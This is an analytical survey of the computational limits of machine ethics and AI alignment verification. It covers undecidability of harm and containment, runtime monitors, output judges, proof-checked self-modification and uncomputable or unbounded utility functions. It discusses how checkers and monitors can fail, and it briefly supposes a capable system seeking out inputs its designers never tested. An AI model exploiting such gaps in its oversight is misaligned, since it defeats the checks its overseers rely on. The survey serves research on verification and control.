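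In *Assessing the Time Efficiency of Ethical Algorithms*, Stenseke and Balkenius regard these analyses as conflicting, but the results may differ only because the agent was given different information in each. If the agent has to work out which acts are wrong, for example by imagining what would happen if everyone did them, duty-based ethics loses much of its advantage.

Stenseke and Balkenius also compared three algorithms in simulated worlds with ten situations, where each act's consequence had a random value between −40 and +40. The algorithms had to discover these values by acting. Each algorithm made 300 decisions, and Stenseke and Balkenius counted its steps.

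The first algorithm tries every act, then compares all the recorded values whenever the situation recurs. The second repeats any act it has found to have a positive value. The third explores like the first but then stores the best act as a rule, "in situation X, do Y". All three stabilized after about 100 decisions. The first and third reached the best values available. The second reached only satisfactory values but was faster than the first. The third used one-twentieth as many resources as the first.

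This reduction in computation comes from looking up old answers, which is as good as working them out again because the situations recur exactly and their values never change. The exploring algorithms also try every harmful act once, which would be unacceptable in a surgical robot. A deontologist would hardly consider the stored rules duties, because they only record which act had the best consequences.

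### The argument from the halting problem

Passamonti (2024), in *Why Machines Can’t Be Moral*, argues that a machine that has learned its moral principles from data can't be a moral agent. He imagines a military drone that is about to bomb an air base when civilians gather next to it. The drone has to reconsider, but if its calculation never ends, it will carry out the strike without ever having decided to. The argument has two premises:

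1. A moral agent must reach a decision about new information in every situation, and in time.
2. Because of the halting problem, no checking machine can determine with certainty that such a drone will always reach one.

The second premise misapplies the theorem. No single checker works for every program, but someone may still be able to prove that this drone always decides. A designer can make the proof easy by adding a clock that aborts the strike unless the drone confirms it within two seconds. The designer then knows that the drone always decides, without having to understand what it has learned. Many neural networks don't need a clock, because they carry out a fixed number of steps for each output.

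The conclusion also doesn't follow from the premises, because the drone may always decide even if nobody can prove that it will. Passamonti has shown at most that we can't be certain the drone is a moral agent.

The argument would apply equally to people, so by its first premise they wouldn't be moral agents either. Passamonti claims that a human operator would always reach a decision, but he gives no argument for this, and people do sometimes freeze or run out of time. If the brain does nothing that a program couldn't do, no general procedure can predict, for every possible person, whether that person will decide. If the brain does more, it still doesn't follow that people always decide in time.

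The example does show that designers should choose carefully what a machine does when it runs out of time. Continuing with the strike is a terrible default. Aborting is better here, but could be worse for a drone dropping water on a fire. A time limit also guarantees only that the drone decides, not that its decisions are ethical. No program can determine for all other programs whether their decisions are ethical.

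### A standard that nobody has to calculate

Utilitarians, who judge outcomes by the total well-being of everyone affected, have a reply to all these results. In 1971 the philosopher R. Eugene Bales distinguished a *standard of rightness*, which is an account of what makes acts right, from a *decision procedure*, which is a method for choosing them. If utilitarianism is only a standard of rightness, utilitarians don't have to use it to choose their acts. John Stuart Mill made a similar point in 1861, when he compared moral rules to the almanac that sailors take to sea because they can't stop to calculate the positions of the stars.

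Calculating the best action can itself be wrong by the utilitarian standard. Suppose a bystander at a cardiac arrest could spend four minutes working out the best response. That response would raise the patient's chance of survival by 5 percentage points, but each minute of delay would lower it by 8. The delay would lower it by 32 points in total, so a utilitarian should want the bystander to follow a first-aid rule immediately.

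Peter Railton developed this view in 1984. He described a man, Juan, who makes an extra trip to see his wife because she is feeling low, although the fare could have paid for a well in a village suffering from drought. Juan acts out of love, without calculating the consequences, but he would change his way of life if he thought it morally indefensible. Railton argued that a consequentialist may do best to have a character like Juan's, even if that character sometimes leads to an act that isn't the best available.

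The reply defeats the claim that intractability refutes utilitarianism, because the theorems concern methods, not standards. But the designer of an agent still needs a method. Under the utilitarian standard, the designer should build the method with the best results, which can be as hard to find as a bounded-optimal program. Stenseke proposes a *moral tractability thesis*: insofar as a theory is meant to guide an agent, it should pose only problems that the agent has the resources to solve. Bales can accept this, since he doesn't claim that the standard guides anyone directly.

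### When nobody knows what the consequences will be

A second objection, which James Lenman made in a 2000 paper, doesn't depend on computing time. Lenman imagined a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman, one of whose distant descendants is Adolf Hitler. Ordinary acts can have such effects too. If you delay a stranger by a minute, you may change when their next child is conceived, and so which child is born and who that child's descendants are. Lenman argued that we can foresee only a tiny part of an act's consequences, so we are *clueless* about which acts have the best consequences.

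An obvious reply is that the unforeseeable effects cancel out in expectation. Suppose helping someone across the road does 10 units of good, and the remote effects are equally likely to be good or bad and typically amount to a million units. Helping then has only about a 50.0004 percent chance of turning out better, but its expected value is still 10 units higher than that of not helping, so an agent that maximises expected value should help.

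In 2016 Hilary Greaves accepted a reply of this kind for simple cases but argued that it fails in complex ones, where we have specific reasons to expect large effects in both directions. Saving children from malaria, for example, affects the future size of the population, which may do good in some ways and harm in others. The expected value of these later effects might be between −500 and +800 units, depending on how we weigh the evidence. If the direct benefit is 100, the total is between −400 and +900, and we can't tell whether it is positive.

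More computing would help only where we already have the evidence and haven't worked out what follows from it. It can't replace measurements nobody has taken, and tiny unmeasured differences can have large effects centuries later. It also can't settle how to weigh conflicting evidence. Solomonoff induction would give a definite probability, but that probability depends on the choice of programming language. With plentiful data the choice would be unimportant, but we have almost no data about the effects of today's acts in 500 years. Two ideal predictors using different languages could therefore disagree about which act is better.

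Cluelessness is a more serious problem for the utilitarian reply than intractability is. Bales and Railton can recommend whatever procedure does best by the standard, but we can't tell which procedure that is if we are clueless about total consequences. Consequentialists can answer that most deontologists share this problem, because they also recognise a duty to do good. But a deontologist who is clueless about consequences can still know that a promise is binding.

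### Shortcuts and duties

A person can treat a rule against breaking promises as a duty or as a shortcut for working out which act has the best consequences. We can tell which by imagining that they could calculate the consequences effortlessly and knew with certainty that breaking this promise would do slightly more good. Someone who uses the rule as a shortcut should now break the promise. Someone who regards it as a duty should keep the promise, because they don't use the rule to estimate consequences. The philosopher Brad Hooker and other *rule consequentialists* would also keep the promise, because they hold that an act is wrong if it violates the rules whose general acceptance would have the best consequences.

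People who rely on a shortcut need evidence that it works. The first-aid rule is justified if people have compared its results with those of slower methods on similar patients, or if delay does so much harm that no slower method could do better. A rule's survival is weak evidence. Stenseke warns of "optimistic conservatism", the assumption that a convention must be good because it has lasted. Once everyone follows a bad convention, it can persist because nobody gains by abandoning it alone. Deontologists don't have to show that a duty produces good results, but they have to justify it in some other way. Faster computers would not remove the need for either kind of justification.

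### What the people affected would agree to

*Contractualists* hold that an act is right if it conforms to principles that the people affected would agree to, or couldn't reasonably reject. Working out such an agreement for every encounter would take far too long. The cognitive scientists Sydney Levine, Nick Chater, Joshua Tenenbaum and Fiery Cushman therefore proposed *resource-rational contractualism*, the view that people approximate the ideal agreement with methods that take less effort, including fixed rules and quick estimates of who gains and loses, and use more demanding methods when the situation justifies it. In 2025 Levine, Tenenbaum and other colleagues proposed the same approach for AI systems that deal with people whose values differ.

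Six people are waiting at a post office, and each will need five minutes at the counter. A woman comes in who only needs a stamp on a form, which takes 20 seconds. The method that takes the least thought is to follow the rule "wait your turn", which would make her wait half an hour. Imagining what everyone would agree to takes slightly more thought. If she goes first, the others lose two minutes between them. They might also accept this as a general policy. Suppose one visit in ten is as quick as hers, and one such visitor arrives during a typical half-hour wait. If quick visitors go first, each person then saves three minutes a visit on average and loses about 18 seconds.

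Asking all six people would come closest to the ideal, but it might take a minute, three times as long as buying the stamp. But if the post office were planning to close the counter for good, thousands of people would feel the effects for years, so several weeks of consultation could be worthwhile.

Thinking a case through is more worthwhile in unfamiliar situations because familiar rules are less reliable there. If a rule gives the wrong answer once in 1,000 cases and each mistake wastes ten minutes, mistakes waste an average of 0.6 seconds per case, so five seconds of thought in every case isn't worthwhile. In an unfamiliar kind of situation, where the rule is wrong a third of the time, mistakes waste an average of 200 seconds per case, so five seconds of thought is worthwhile as long as it corrects most of them.

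Experiments support part of this account. In a 2020 study by Levine, Tenenbaum, Cushman and colleagues, participants read about an angler who wanted to use a new, more effective hook. A few anglers could use it without harm, but the fish would die out if many did. Participants judged the angler more harshly when many others also wanted to use the hook, even though his use alone would do no damage in either case. They seemed to consider what would happen if everyone felt free to do the same. Edmond Awad, Levine and colleagues also found that people accept some exceptions to the rule against cutting in line, depending on the circumstances.

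These results are hard to explain if people only apply fixed rules or only add up the consequences of a single act. They don't show that people put the right amount of effort into moral decisions, and that would be hard to test without an independent measure of the time and effort that thinking takes. They also describe only how people judge, so they don't settle how people or AI systems should.

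Finding the ideal agreement can also be intractable. Suppose two heirs agree on the value of every item in an estate and want to divide the items as equally as possible. Finding the most equal division is NP-hard, although a nearly equal one is usually easy to find. A more serious problem is that an agreement depends on who takes part and on what happens if they refuse. A tenant with nowhere else to go may accept unfair terms, while animals and future generations can't bargain at all. However much computing time an AI system has, its designers have to decide whom to include and what bargaining position to give them before it can approximate an agreement.

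## Whether a program can decide that another program is ethical

Whichever ethical theory an AI system's designers choose, someone has to check that the finished system follows it. People can't test every situation the system might face, so it would be very useful to have a program that reads the system's code and determines whether it will ever do wrong. No program can do this correctly for every system. Researchers disagree about how much this limit matters to designers who only have to check the systems they choose to build.

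### A program that computes and then does harm

Alfonseca and colleagues split the task of containing a dangerous machine into two functions. *Harm* takes a program and its input, which may include the state of the world, and determines whether running the program will harm people. *Control* blocks the program if Harm outputs "yes" and lets it run otherwise. They prove that no program can compute Harm:

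1. Take any program T and any input I. Running T on I harms nobody, because T has no connection to the outside world.
2. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that runs T on I and then carries out some definite harmful act.
3. If T halts on I, HaltHarm reaches the harmful act. If T runs forever, HaltHarm never reaches it. So HaltHarm does harm exactly if T halts on I.
4. Anyone who could compute Harm could therefore apply it to HaltHarm and learn whether T halts on I.
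5. No program can determine that for every T and I, so no program can compute Harm.

The proof concerns all programs, but people want to contain one particular machine. The theorem applies to a single machine only if some inputs would make it behave like HaltHarm, for instance because it obeys every order, including "run this program and hurt someone when it stops". To close the gap, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine can simulate any program and that its programming language includes at least one harmful operation. These assumptions aren't enough, because they also hold for a machine that runs any program a user submits and prints the result, but never uses its harmful operation. For that machine, "harmless" is the right answer for every input.

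The definition of containment is also strict. A machine counts as containable only if a control strategy blocks everything harmful and permits everything else. A checker that blocks whatever it can't prove harmless fails this test, even though it lets no harm through.

Alfonseca and colleagues concede that approximate checking remains possible, with an error rate that is at best arbitrarily small but positive. The kind of error matters more than the rate, because wrongly approving one harmful program in 100 could be disastrous, while wrongly blocking one harmless program in 100 is a nuisance. The theorem doesn't rule out a checker that never approves a harmful program, as long as the checker may block many harmless ones.

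### A right choice that no robot can always recognise

*Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Englert, Siebert and Ziegler, 2014) uses the same mathematics to construct a moral dilemma for a robot. An engineer with a criminal past has written the software that will control a railway switch. A robot guard must keep her in custody if the software would ever send a train onto a track where people are working, and must release her if it wouldn't. The robot has the complete source code and no time limit, and nothing in the situation is random. In every such case one of the two choices is right, but no program can identify it every time.

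The engineer then promises that her software always responds within a time proportional to the length of its input. Englert and colleagues show that the robot still can't decide, even though this promise rules out endless loops. For any program B, the engineer could write software that, given an input of $n$ bits, runs B for $n$ steps and then stops. If B has finished by then, the software sends the train the wrong way, and otherwise it does nothing. The software always stops promptly, but a dangerous input exists exactly if B halts. If B halts after a billion steps, every input shorter than a billion bits is harmless.

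The robot can test the software on one input after another, and it will eventually find a dangerous one if the software is malicious. But if the software is harmless, the search never ends, so an innocent engineer stays in custody.

Alfonseca and colleagues' proof relies on a program that may never stop. In the railway proof, every run can be short, and the problem is still undecidable because the supply of inputs is unlimited. The railway proof also concerns whether the software ever carries out a particular instruction, which Rice's theorem doesn't cover directly because that isn't always a property of the function a program computes.

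Brennan has argued that compliance with AI ethics is undecidable too. This follows from Rice's theorem for rules about a program's outputs that some programs obey and others break. The problem can therefore arise even when an ethical code is precise and undisputed.

Englert and colleagues worry that governments will use such theorems to excuse a war crime by an autonomous weapon as "unfortunate yet *provably* unavoidable". The excuse fails because the theorems show only that every checker fails on some programs. They don't show that the weapon's program was one of them, or that anyone had to deploy a weapon they couldn't check. Englert and colleagues oppose such weapons altogether. For intelligent machines in general, they recommend that the law require producers to supply a specification, the software, and a proof that a computer can check.

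It is hard to say how often a checker must fail. Englert and colleagues point out that there are infinitely many programs, so the share a checker gets right depends on how we count them. Even changing how the programs' text is encoded can greatly alter that share.

### Choosing which program to build

The robot guard has to judge whatever the engineer hands over, but a designer who can't tell whether a design is safe can throw it away and choose another. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) makes this its main reply to the undecidability results. A version appeared in *Scientific Reports* in 2025.

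Melo and colleagues propose starting with a few components that provably have some desired property, and combining them only in ways that provably preserve it. Designers can build an unlimited number of systems this way, all of which have the property. Suppose the property is "always halts". A layer of a neural network carries out a fixed number of additions and multiplications, so it halts. If two programs halt, running one after the other halts too, so a network of 100 layers also halts. But repeating a program until some condition holds may go on forever, so designers can't use unlimited loops. A language model that produces one word at a time halts after each word, but an agent that keeps calling the model until it outputs "finished" may never stop. Melo and colleagues would add a counter that ends the process after a fixed number of steps.

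Designers have to prove that a way of combining parts preserves the property, because often it doesn't. *CAGE* (2026), an unreviewed preprint about AI agents that use software tools, proves that two separate guarantees can both hold while the combination is unsafe. For example, suppose a bridge can carry 100 tons when dry and 90 when wet, and an agent reads that the bridge is dry and that a truck weighs 86 tons, give or take 8. The truck can cross safely if only one reading is wrong, because a dry bridge can carry 94 tons and a wet one can carry 86. If both are wrong, a 94-ton truck may drive onto a wet bridge that can carry only 90.

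Melo and colleagues also claim that a guarantee of halting makes other properties decidable, including alignment, by which they mean that every output is acceptable for its input. The railway software is a counterexample, because it always halts and is still undecidable. The claim does hold if the time limit is a fixed number. A program that stops within 1,000 steps and reads at most one bit per step can distinguish only finitely many inputs, so a checker can in principle try them all, though this may take far too long. As Melo and colleagues say, making alignment decidable doesn't make a system aligned, since the check may show that it isn't.

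They therefore suggest a design that avoids the search. A second program, the *judge*, examines each output together with the input that led to it. If the judge approves the output, the system uses it. If not, the system uses a default output that the judge is known to approve. The judge therefore approves every output of the whole system, however large the model is and whatever it has learned. For example, a network that estimates the probability that a picture shows a cat might output 1.3. A simple wrapper changes any number above 1 to 1 and any number below 0 to 0, so we know the result will be between 0 and 1 without studying the network.

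The guarantee requires the judge to run and halt every time. It also relies on a default that is usually less useful than a good answer. A medical assistant that replies "ask a doctor" whenever the judge rejects its answer may be safe but hardly worth having.

Every input also needs an acceptable default, and doing nothing isn't always acceptable, as with the drone that drops water on a fire. The judge may need a record of earlier outputs, because a judge that checks each prescription separately would approve two drugs that are deadly only in combination.

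The largest drawback is that the judge must already encode the ethical standards. In the proof, "aligned" means only "approved by the judge", so a judge with bad values guarantees bad outputs just as reliably. A judge that checks whether an output is a number between 0 and 1 takes one line of code, but writing one that enforces "do not manipulate people" may be as hard as building an ethical agent.

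### Rules that a monitor can enforce

A judge that works while the system runs doesn't have to predict everything the system might do. In 2000 the computer scientist Fred Schneider worked out which rules such a monitor can enforce. His monitor checks each step of a program, using only a record of what the program has done so far in the current run, and stops the program just before a step that would break the rule. It can enforce a rule only if every violation happens at a definite step and nothing the program does later can undo it. Computer scientists call these rules *safety properties*.

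| Rule | Can a monitor enforce it by stopping the program? |
|---|---|
| Never open the floodgate before sending a warning | Yes, because it can stop the program when it tries to open the gate too early |
| Reply to every patient eventually | No, because however long the patient has waited, a reply may still come |
| Reply to every patient within an hour | No, because stopping the program doesn't produce a reply |
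| Treat applicants the same whatever their names | No, because one run doesn't show how the program would have treated someone else |

Prohibitions fit this scheme well, but most duties to help or be fair don't. A monitor that can also replace or add actions, like Melo and colleagues' judge, can enforce more rules. It could send the patient a standard reply after 59 minutes, which would satisfy the rule but might not help the patient.

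A monitor can easily deal with HaltHarm without knowing whether T will halt. It lets the program run and blocks the harmful act if the program attempts it. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) says Alfonseca and colleagues showed that it is undecidable at run time whether an action will cause harm. This is looser than their theorem, which is about predicting what a program will do before it runs.

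Real harm is more difficult to stop than HaltHarm's because it rarely comes from a single labelled instruction. If an agent orders chemicals by email, a monitor can check the email before it is sent, but whether anyone gets hurt depends on what other people do with the chemicals weeks later. The monitor must either predict this or follow a cruder rule, such as "never order these chemicals", that also blocks some harmless orders. Researchers have proved that, in some settings, no efficient filter on a language model's inputs or outputs can catch everything harmful.

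### Claims that nobody can certify alignment

Several recent papers argue that certifying alignment is impossible or intractable even when the system is an ordinary neural network. *No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026), an unreviewed preprint, argues that no verifier is sound, complete and tractable at once. A sound verifier never certifies a misaligned system, a complete verifier certifies every aligned one, and a tractable verifier runs in polynomial time.

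One of the two arguments uses known results. For programs in general, Rice's theorem rules out a verifier that is always right. Agarwal concedes that the theorem doesn't cover today's language models, because they read a limited amount of text and calculate with limited precision. For ordinary neural networks, checking even simple properties is NP-complete. Unless P equals NP, this alone is enough to show that no verifier can be sound, complete and fast.

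The other argument, which Agarwal calls the statistical barrier, is that a fast verifier can test only finitely many inputs, and a misaligned system might behave well on all of them. Suppose a system takes a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if the number is above some threshold. Agarwal counts the system as aligned if its threshold is at most 0.05. A system with a threshold of 0.04 is aligned and one with a threshold of 0.06 isn't, but they differ only on inputs between those two numbers. A verifier that tests no inputs in that range can't tell them apart.

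But a verifier that knows the limit would test the input 0.05, on which the two systems differ. A verifier that can read the system's code doesn't need to test anything, because the threshold is written there. Reading code can also establish what a program does on infinitely many inputs. For example, if the last line of a program reduces any speed above 50 to 50, the program never outputs a higher speed. The statistical barrier therefore limits only verification by testing. It still matters in practice, because people mostly check large neural networks by testing them and can't yet learn much from reading their billions of weights.

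Agarwal also shows that a verifier can have any two of the three properties of soundness, completeness and speed. Exact solvers are sound and complete but may take exponential time. A program that always outputs "aligned" is complete and fast but useless. Other tools are sound and fast but certify only some safe systems, and Melo and colleagues' approach requires tools of this kind. The verifier in their approach only has to recognise the system the designer built, not every aligned system.

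Such tools can be much more useful for some inputs than for others. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026), another unreviewed preprint, tests a certificate about how sensitive a model's representation of a text is to edits. The certificate is sound, but the condition it depends on held for 98 to 100 percent of long paragraphs and only 20 to 30 percent of short, adversarial queries. A different certificate, for an agent's actions, did better than a list of forbidden actions at handling unsafe actions that the researchers had inserted.

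In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) claims that verifying safety is coNP-complete (as hard as showing that a SAT problem has no solution), even if the verifier may tolerate some errors. The proof takes any logical formula with $m$ yes-or-no variables and constructs an agent that receives values for those variables. The agent acts safely if the values make the formula true and unsafely if they make it false. It is therefore perfectly safe exactly when the formula is true for all $2^m$ inputs, and checking that is a standard coNP-complete problem.

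Perfect safety is therefore hard to verify in the worst case, but the claim about tolerating errors is much weaker than it sounds. If a single input is unsafe, the agent's error rate is $2^{-m}$, so the proof works only if the tolerated rate is lower than that. Yao suggests that society will demand an error rate of at most one in a billion. At that rate, the proof applies only if $m$ is at most 29, which allows at most about 540 million inputs, and an ordinary computer can test them all. The proof does not cover larger agents, and random testing can help with those. If one input in a billion were unsafe, three billion random tests would have about a 95 percent chance of finding an unsafe one.

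Yao's best reply is that random tests are the wrong standard for a capable AI system. A system with its own goals may search for the rare situations its designers failed to test, and so may anyone who wants to misuse it. This is a good reason to prefer proofs to tests when the stakes are high. But the theorem doesn't rule out such proofs for a system designed to make them easy.

Yao also claims, mistakenly, that robustly safe neural networks make up exactly zero percent of all possible networks, because a tiny change to the weights can always make a safe network unsafe. Yao assumes that the safety margin changes continuously with the weights, which implies that a network that is safe by some margin stays safe after any small enough change. The paper is an unreviewed preprint. Yao used language models to help develop the proofs and says a computer check of the main theorems is still in progress.

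In a position paper, also unreviewed, Großmann cites both Agarwal and Yao and argues that nobody can guarantee alignment across open-ended conditions. Großmann grants that these are worst-case results and don't make every restricted system hard to verify. On this point the paper is closer to Melo and colleagues than its title suggests.

Großmann's more distinctive objection is that aligned systems can do harm together. Suppose one bookseller's program sets its price at 1.27 times a competitor's, and the competitor's program sets its price at 0.998 times the first seller's. Each rule is reasonable if the other price stays fixed, but together they raise the price of a \$20 book to over \$24,000 in 30 rounds. Certifying each program separately wouldn't prevent this, because the harm comes from their interaction. A designer who controls both programs can add a proven price limit, but most of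 the programs that an AI system interacts with after its release belong to other people.

### Systems of every size

Gumbau Mezquita (2026) replies to Melo and colleagues in an unreviewed preprint, *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. He accepts that a checker can in principle verify any single finite system, though the search may be impractically long. But he points out that no checker can verify safety for all possible finite systems at once, which follows from a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950.

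To see why finiteness doesn't help here, suppose we want to check that a program doesn't halt within $n$ steps. We can do this for $n = 1{,}000$ or $n = 1{,}000{,}000$ by running the program, but doing it for every $n$ means finding out whether the program ever halts. The engineer's railway software relies on the same idea, with the length of the input in place of $n$.

The reply refutes the claim that finite, halting machines make alignment decidable in general. But someone who builds a machine with 64 gigabytes of memory only needs a certificate for that machine, and even a certificate for every machine with up to a terabyte would cover only finitely many cases. Gumbau Mezquita answers that the certificate has to cover all sizes because a general AI system may rewrite itself, and nobody knows which system it will become. His objection therefore depends on what he proves about self-modification.

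### Programs that rewrite themselves

Gumbau Mezquita describes self-modification as a computable rule, $\Phi$, that turns each program $x$ into its next version, $\Phi(x)$. He assumes some technical conditions and that the rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one. He proves that no algorithm can determine, for every $x$, whether $x$ and $\Phi(x)$ are either both safe or both unsafe. He concludes that no algorithm can determine whether the next version will be safe, even if we know the current one is. If so, only a system that has stopped changing its behaviour could have a lasting safety certificate.

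The conclusion doesn't follow from the theorem, as his own example shows. In the example, a program counts as safe if it gives an output for every input, and the rule produces a program that gives an output for no input except possibly 0. The next version is therefore never safe, and anyone can predict this without calculation. No algorithm can determine whether the *current* version is safe, but he assumes in his conclusion that this is known.

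The conclusion is true for some other rules. Suppose a program counts as safe if it responds correctly to the input 0, and the update makes it respond to 0 as the current version responds to 1. Knowing that the current version is safe then doesn't help determine whether the next one is, and no algorithm can determine how every program responds to 1. An update can be dangerous in this way whenever it uses behaviour that nobody has checked.

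An agent can avoid the problem by using a fixed checker to control changes to itself. The agent may propose any new version, but the checker installs it only if it comes with a proof that it is safe. The checker only has to go through the given proof line by line, which always ends, rather than decide whether an arbitrary program is safe. If the axioms are true, this rule never turns a safe program into an unsafe one, so Gumbau Mezquita's theorem doesn't apply. The agent can keep installing new versions as long as it finds proofs for them.

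Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the theorem fails if designers restrict the permitted changes, which gives up some capacity for self-improvement. But he holds that requiring proofs doesn't remove the logical difficulty, because there is no general guarantee that re-certification will work. The checker can't approve every safe version, but it doesn't have to in order to keep out the unsafe ones.

He also argues that a second AI system can't solve the problem by supervising the first, because an adequate supervisor would have to be just as general and would need its own supervisor. A proof checker is a counterexample. It can be a short, unchanging program and still oversee a far more capable agent, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one.

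The agent still has to reject every safe change for which it finds no proof. Some proofs are too long to find, and others don't exist because, as Kurt Gödel showed in 1931, any consistent set of axioms that covers basic arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable. This requirement would probably exclude most changes to a large neural network, since people can prove very little about such networks. The agent also has to wait for each check to finish, because if it starts using a new version earlier, it acts without a certificate until then.

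Melo and colleagues' judge reduces the first drawback. If the judge sits outside the part of the system that can change, the proof that every output is acceptable covers any network inside, so the agent can retrain or replace the network without a new proof. Only safety requires a proof, so the agent can use ordinary tests to find out whether a change makes it more capable. Legg showed that formal systems can't prove how powerful very general predictors are, but this design doesn't need such a proof.

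The agent also can't easily replace its checker. To install a new checker that uses the same axioms, it would first have to prove that every program those axioms prove safe is safe. By Martin Löb's 1955 theorem, if the axioms could prove this for every program, they could also prove that every program is safe, including the dangerous ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this obstacle for self-modifying agents in 2013. The simplest way around it is never to change the checker, but then the agent can't improve its standard of proof, though it can improve everything else.

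The definition of safety has to stay fixed too, because an agent that could rewrite it could make any change count as safe. But if the designers got the definition wrong, each new version comes with a valid proof that it meets the wrong definition.

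## Giving an agent a goal that cannot be evaluated exactly

Even if the designers define the right goal, there may be no program that can calculate how well the agent has met it. Suppose an agent gains 10 points if someone ever presses a certain button, and loses 10 if nobody does. A press proves that the agent has succeeded, but no finite record can prove that it has failed, because someone may still press the button later. A program that searched the whole history of the world for a press would run forever if there wasn't one.

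### Whether a goal has to be computable

Demski (2020), in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, uses the button to argue against the view that a rational agent's preferences must be a computable function of complete physical worlds. A function is computable in this sense if a program can read a description of any world and always stop with a value as close to the true one as we like. The program reads only finitely many facts before it stops, so the facts it hasn't read must make almost no difference to the value. The button goal violates this requirement because, after any number of days without a press, one more day can still change the result by 20 points.

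People accept the requirement because an agent has to use its goal in calculations. Demski replies that the agent only needs expectations, which can be about events such as "nobody has pressed the button in three days" instead of whole worlds. The expectations have to be consistent with each other, and the agent has to update them as it learns more. Suppose the agent gives a probability of 1/2 to the button never being pressed, 1/4 to a first press on day 1, 1/8 to a first press on day 2, and so on.

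| Days without a press | Probability of a press at some time | Expected points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | −3.3 |
| 3 | 1/9 | −7.8 |
| 10 | 1/1,025 | −9.98 |

These figures are easy to calculate, although no program can compute the goal itself. An agent that could reach the button would press it immediately, because doing so would guarantee the 10 points.

A reviewer of the essay objects that the example depends on a convenient set of probabilities. Suppose coin tosses determine a program, and a machine presses the button if and when that program halts. The agent can calculate the probability that the machine presses the button on any particular day. But the probability that the machine ever presses it is the probability that a random program halts, which no program can compute.

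Demski proposes that the agent use logical induction, which gives reasoners with limited computing power workable probabilities for facts they haven't calculated. He concedes that if waiting has some benefit, such an agent might put off pressing the button forever while always expecting to press it later. That expectation would be false, but it would never contradict anything the agent had observed.

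The reviewer also doubts that anyone needs uncomputable goals. Designers can often avoid them by adding a deadline or giving later times less weight. The drawback for a goal such as "civilisation never collapses" is that the agent then cares less about a collapse in the distant future.

Some goals have no best plan. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which extends AIXI to goals other than reward, gives the example of an action that the agent should take eventually but that is always better one step later. Suppose that first pressing a button on day $t$ is worth $1 - 1/t$, and never pressing it is worth 0. An agent can settle for pressing on day 100, since no plan beats that by more than 0.01, but it has to commit to the plan. If it reconsiders every day, waiting one more day always looks slightly better, so it never presses and gets 0.

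### Utilities without a limit

An agent's expected utilities may also fail to exist. In *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, de Blanc (2007) considered an agent that, like AIXI, gives some probability to every computable environment that fits its data, where some program can compute a positive lower bound on each probability. He proved that the expected values of a computable utility function then converge if and only if the function is bounded, meaning that its values always stay between two fixed limits.

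The expected values fail to converge because short programs can describe enormous utilities. A program of 100 characters, at eight bits each, has a weight of $2^{-800}$, or about $10^{-241}$. But $9^{9^9}$, which takes only a few characters to write, has about 370 million digits. If a 100-character program describes a world where the agent receives that much utility, it contributes far more than 1 to the expected value. As programs get longer, the largest utility they can describe grows faster than any computable function, while the lower bound on their probabilities shrinks only at a computable rate. The sum therefore has infinitely many terms of size 1 or more and does not converge.

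In a second paper, *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, de Blanc (2009) extended the argument to agents that act repeatedly. If utility depends on what the agent perceives and a program can find perceptions that guarantee arbitrarily high utility, then every policy, including doing nothing, has an expected utility that is infinite or undefined. The agent therefore can't use expected utility to choose between policies. More data doesn't help, because there are always environments that fit everything the agent has seen so far and give an enormous reward later.

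De Blanc suggests several ways to make expected utility converge. The agent could consider fewer environments, or base its utility on something other than its own perceptions. An uncomputable utility function can also work. His example is the length of the shortest program that generates everything the agent perceives. This length has no upper limit, but for the output of the $i$th program on a list, it is at most roughly $\log_2 i$. If that program has weight $2^{-i}$, the expected utility converges.

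The simplest solution is to bound utility, as AIXI does by discounting its rewards. But a bound changes which risks the agent will take. Suppose a designer values saving $n$ lives at

$$u(n) = \frac{n}{n + 1{,}000{,}000},$$

which never reaches 1. Saving a million people for certain is worth 0.5. An even chance of saving a billion is worth slightly less, and so is an even chance of saving any larger number. Many people would find this too cautious. On the other hand, a one-in-a-million chance of saving any number of people is worth less than saving two people for certain, so nobody can make the agent sacrifice thousands by promising it astronomical numbers. The constant of one million determines both choices, and the convergence theorem gives the designer no help in picking it.

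### A goal defined by a deliberation nobody can run

Designers who don't know what is valuable could define the goal as whatever people would decide is valuable after thinking about it properly. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this approach *indirect normativity*. *A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) made it precise. Roughly, it imagines a program that behaves like a particular person, placed in a simulated environment with powerful computers and as much time as it needs. The person eventually decides what is valuable, and the AI system's goal is to do well by that standard.

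The goal is well defined even though nobody can run the deliberation. Suppose the definition includes a limit of $10^{100}$ steps and a default verdict in case the person hasn't finished by then. The verdict is then computable, unlike the button goal, but computing it would take far too long.

The case for this approach is that defining a goal and evaluating it are separate tasks. For example, the number of primes below $10^{100}$ is well defined, and mathematicians know that it is about $4.36 \times 10^{97}$, although nobody has computed it exactly. An agent could similarly be confident that the deliberation would condemn poisoning a city, without simulating any of it. Christiano's *Indirect decision theory* applies the same idea to possible worlds, defining a world's utility as how good he would judge it after idealised reflection.

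Uncertainty about the verdict can also make the agent cautious. Suppose it is 99 percent sure that the person would approve of a plan. If approval is worth 1 and disapproval is worth −1,000, the plan's expected value is $0.99 - 10 = -9.01$, so the agent should not carry it out until it knows more.

This caution depends on the agent knowing how reliable its guesses are. Mathematicians know how primes thin out, but nobody has evidence of what a person would conclude after a million years of thought. The agent's guesses are likely to be worst for plans unlike anything people have considered, and a powerful agent would have many such plans to choose from. Suppose 1,000 plans are all worth 0, and the agent's guesses have random errors with a standard deviation of 10. The best-looking plan will then seem to be worth about 32. The agent would choose that plan for its apparent value unless it knew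 its guesses were pure error and ignored them.

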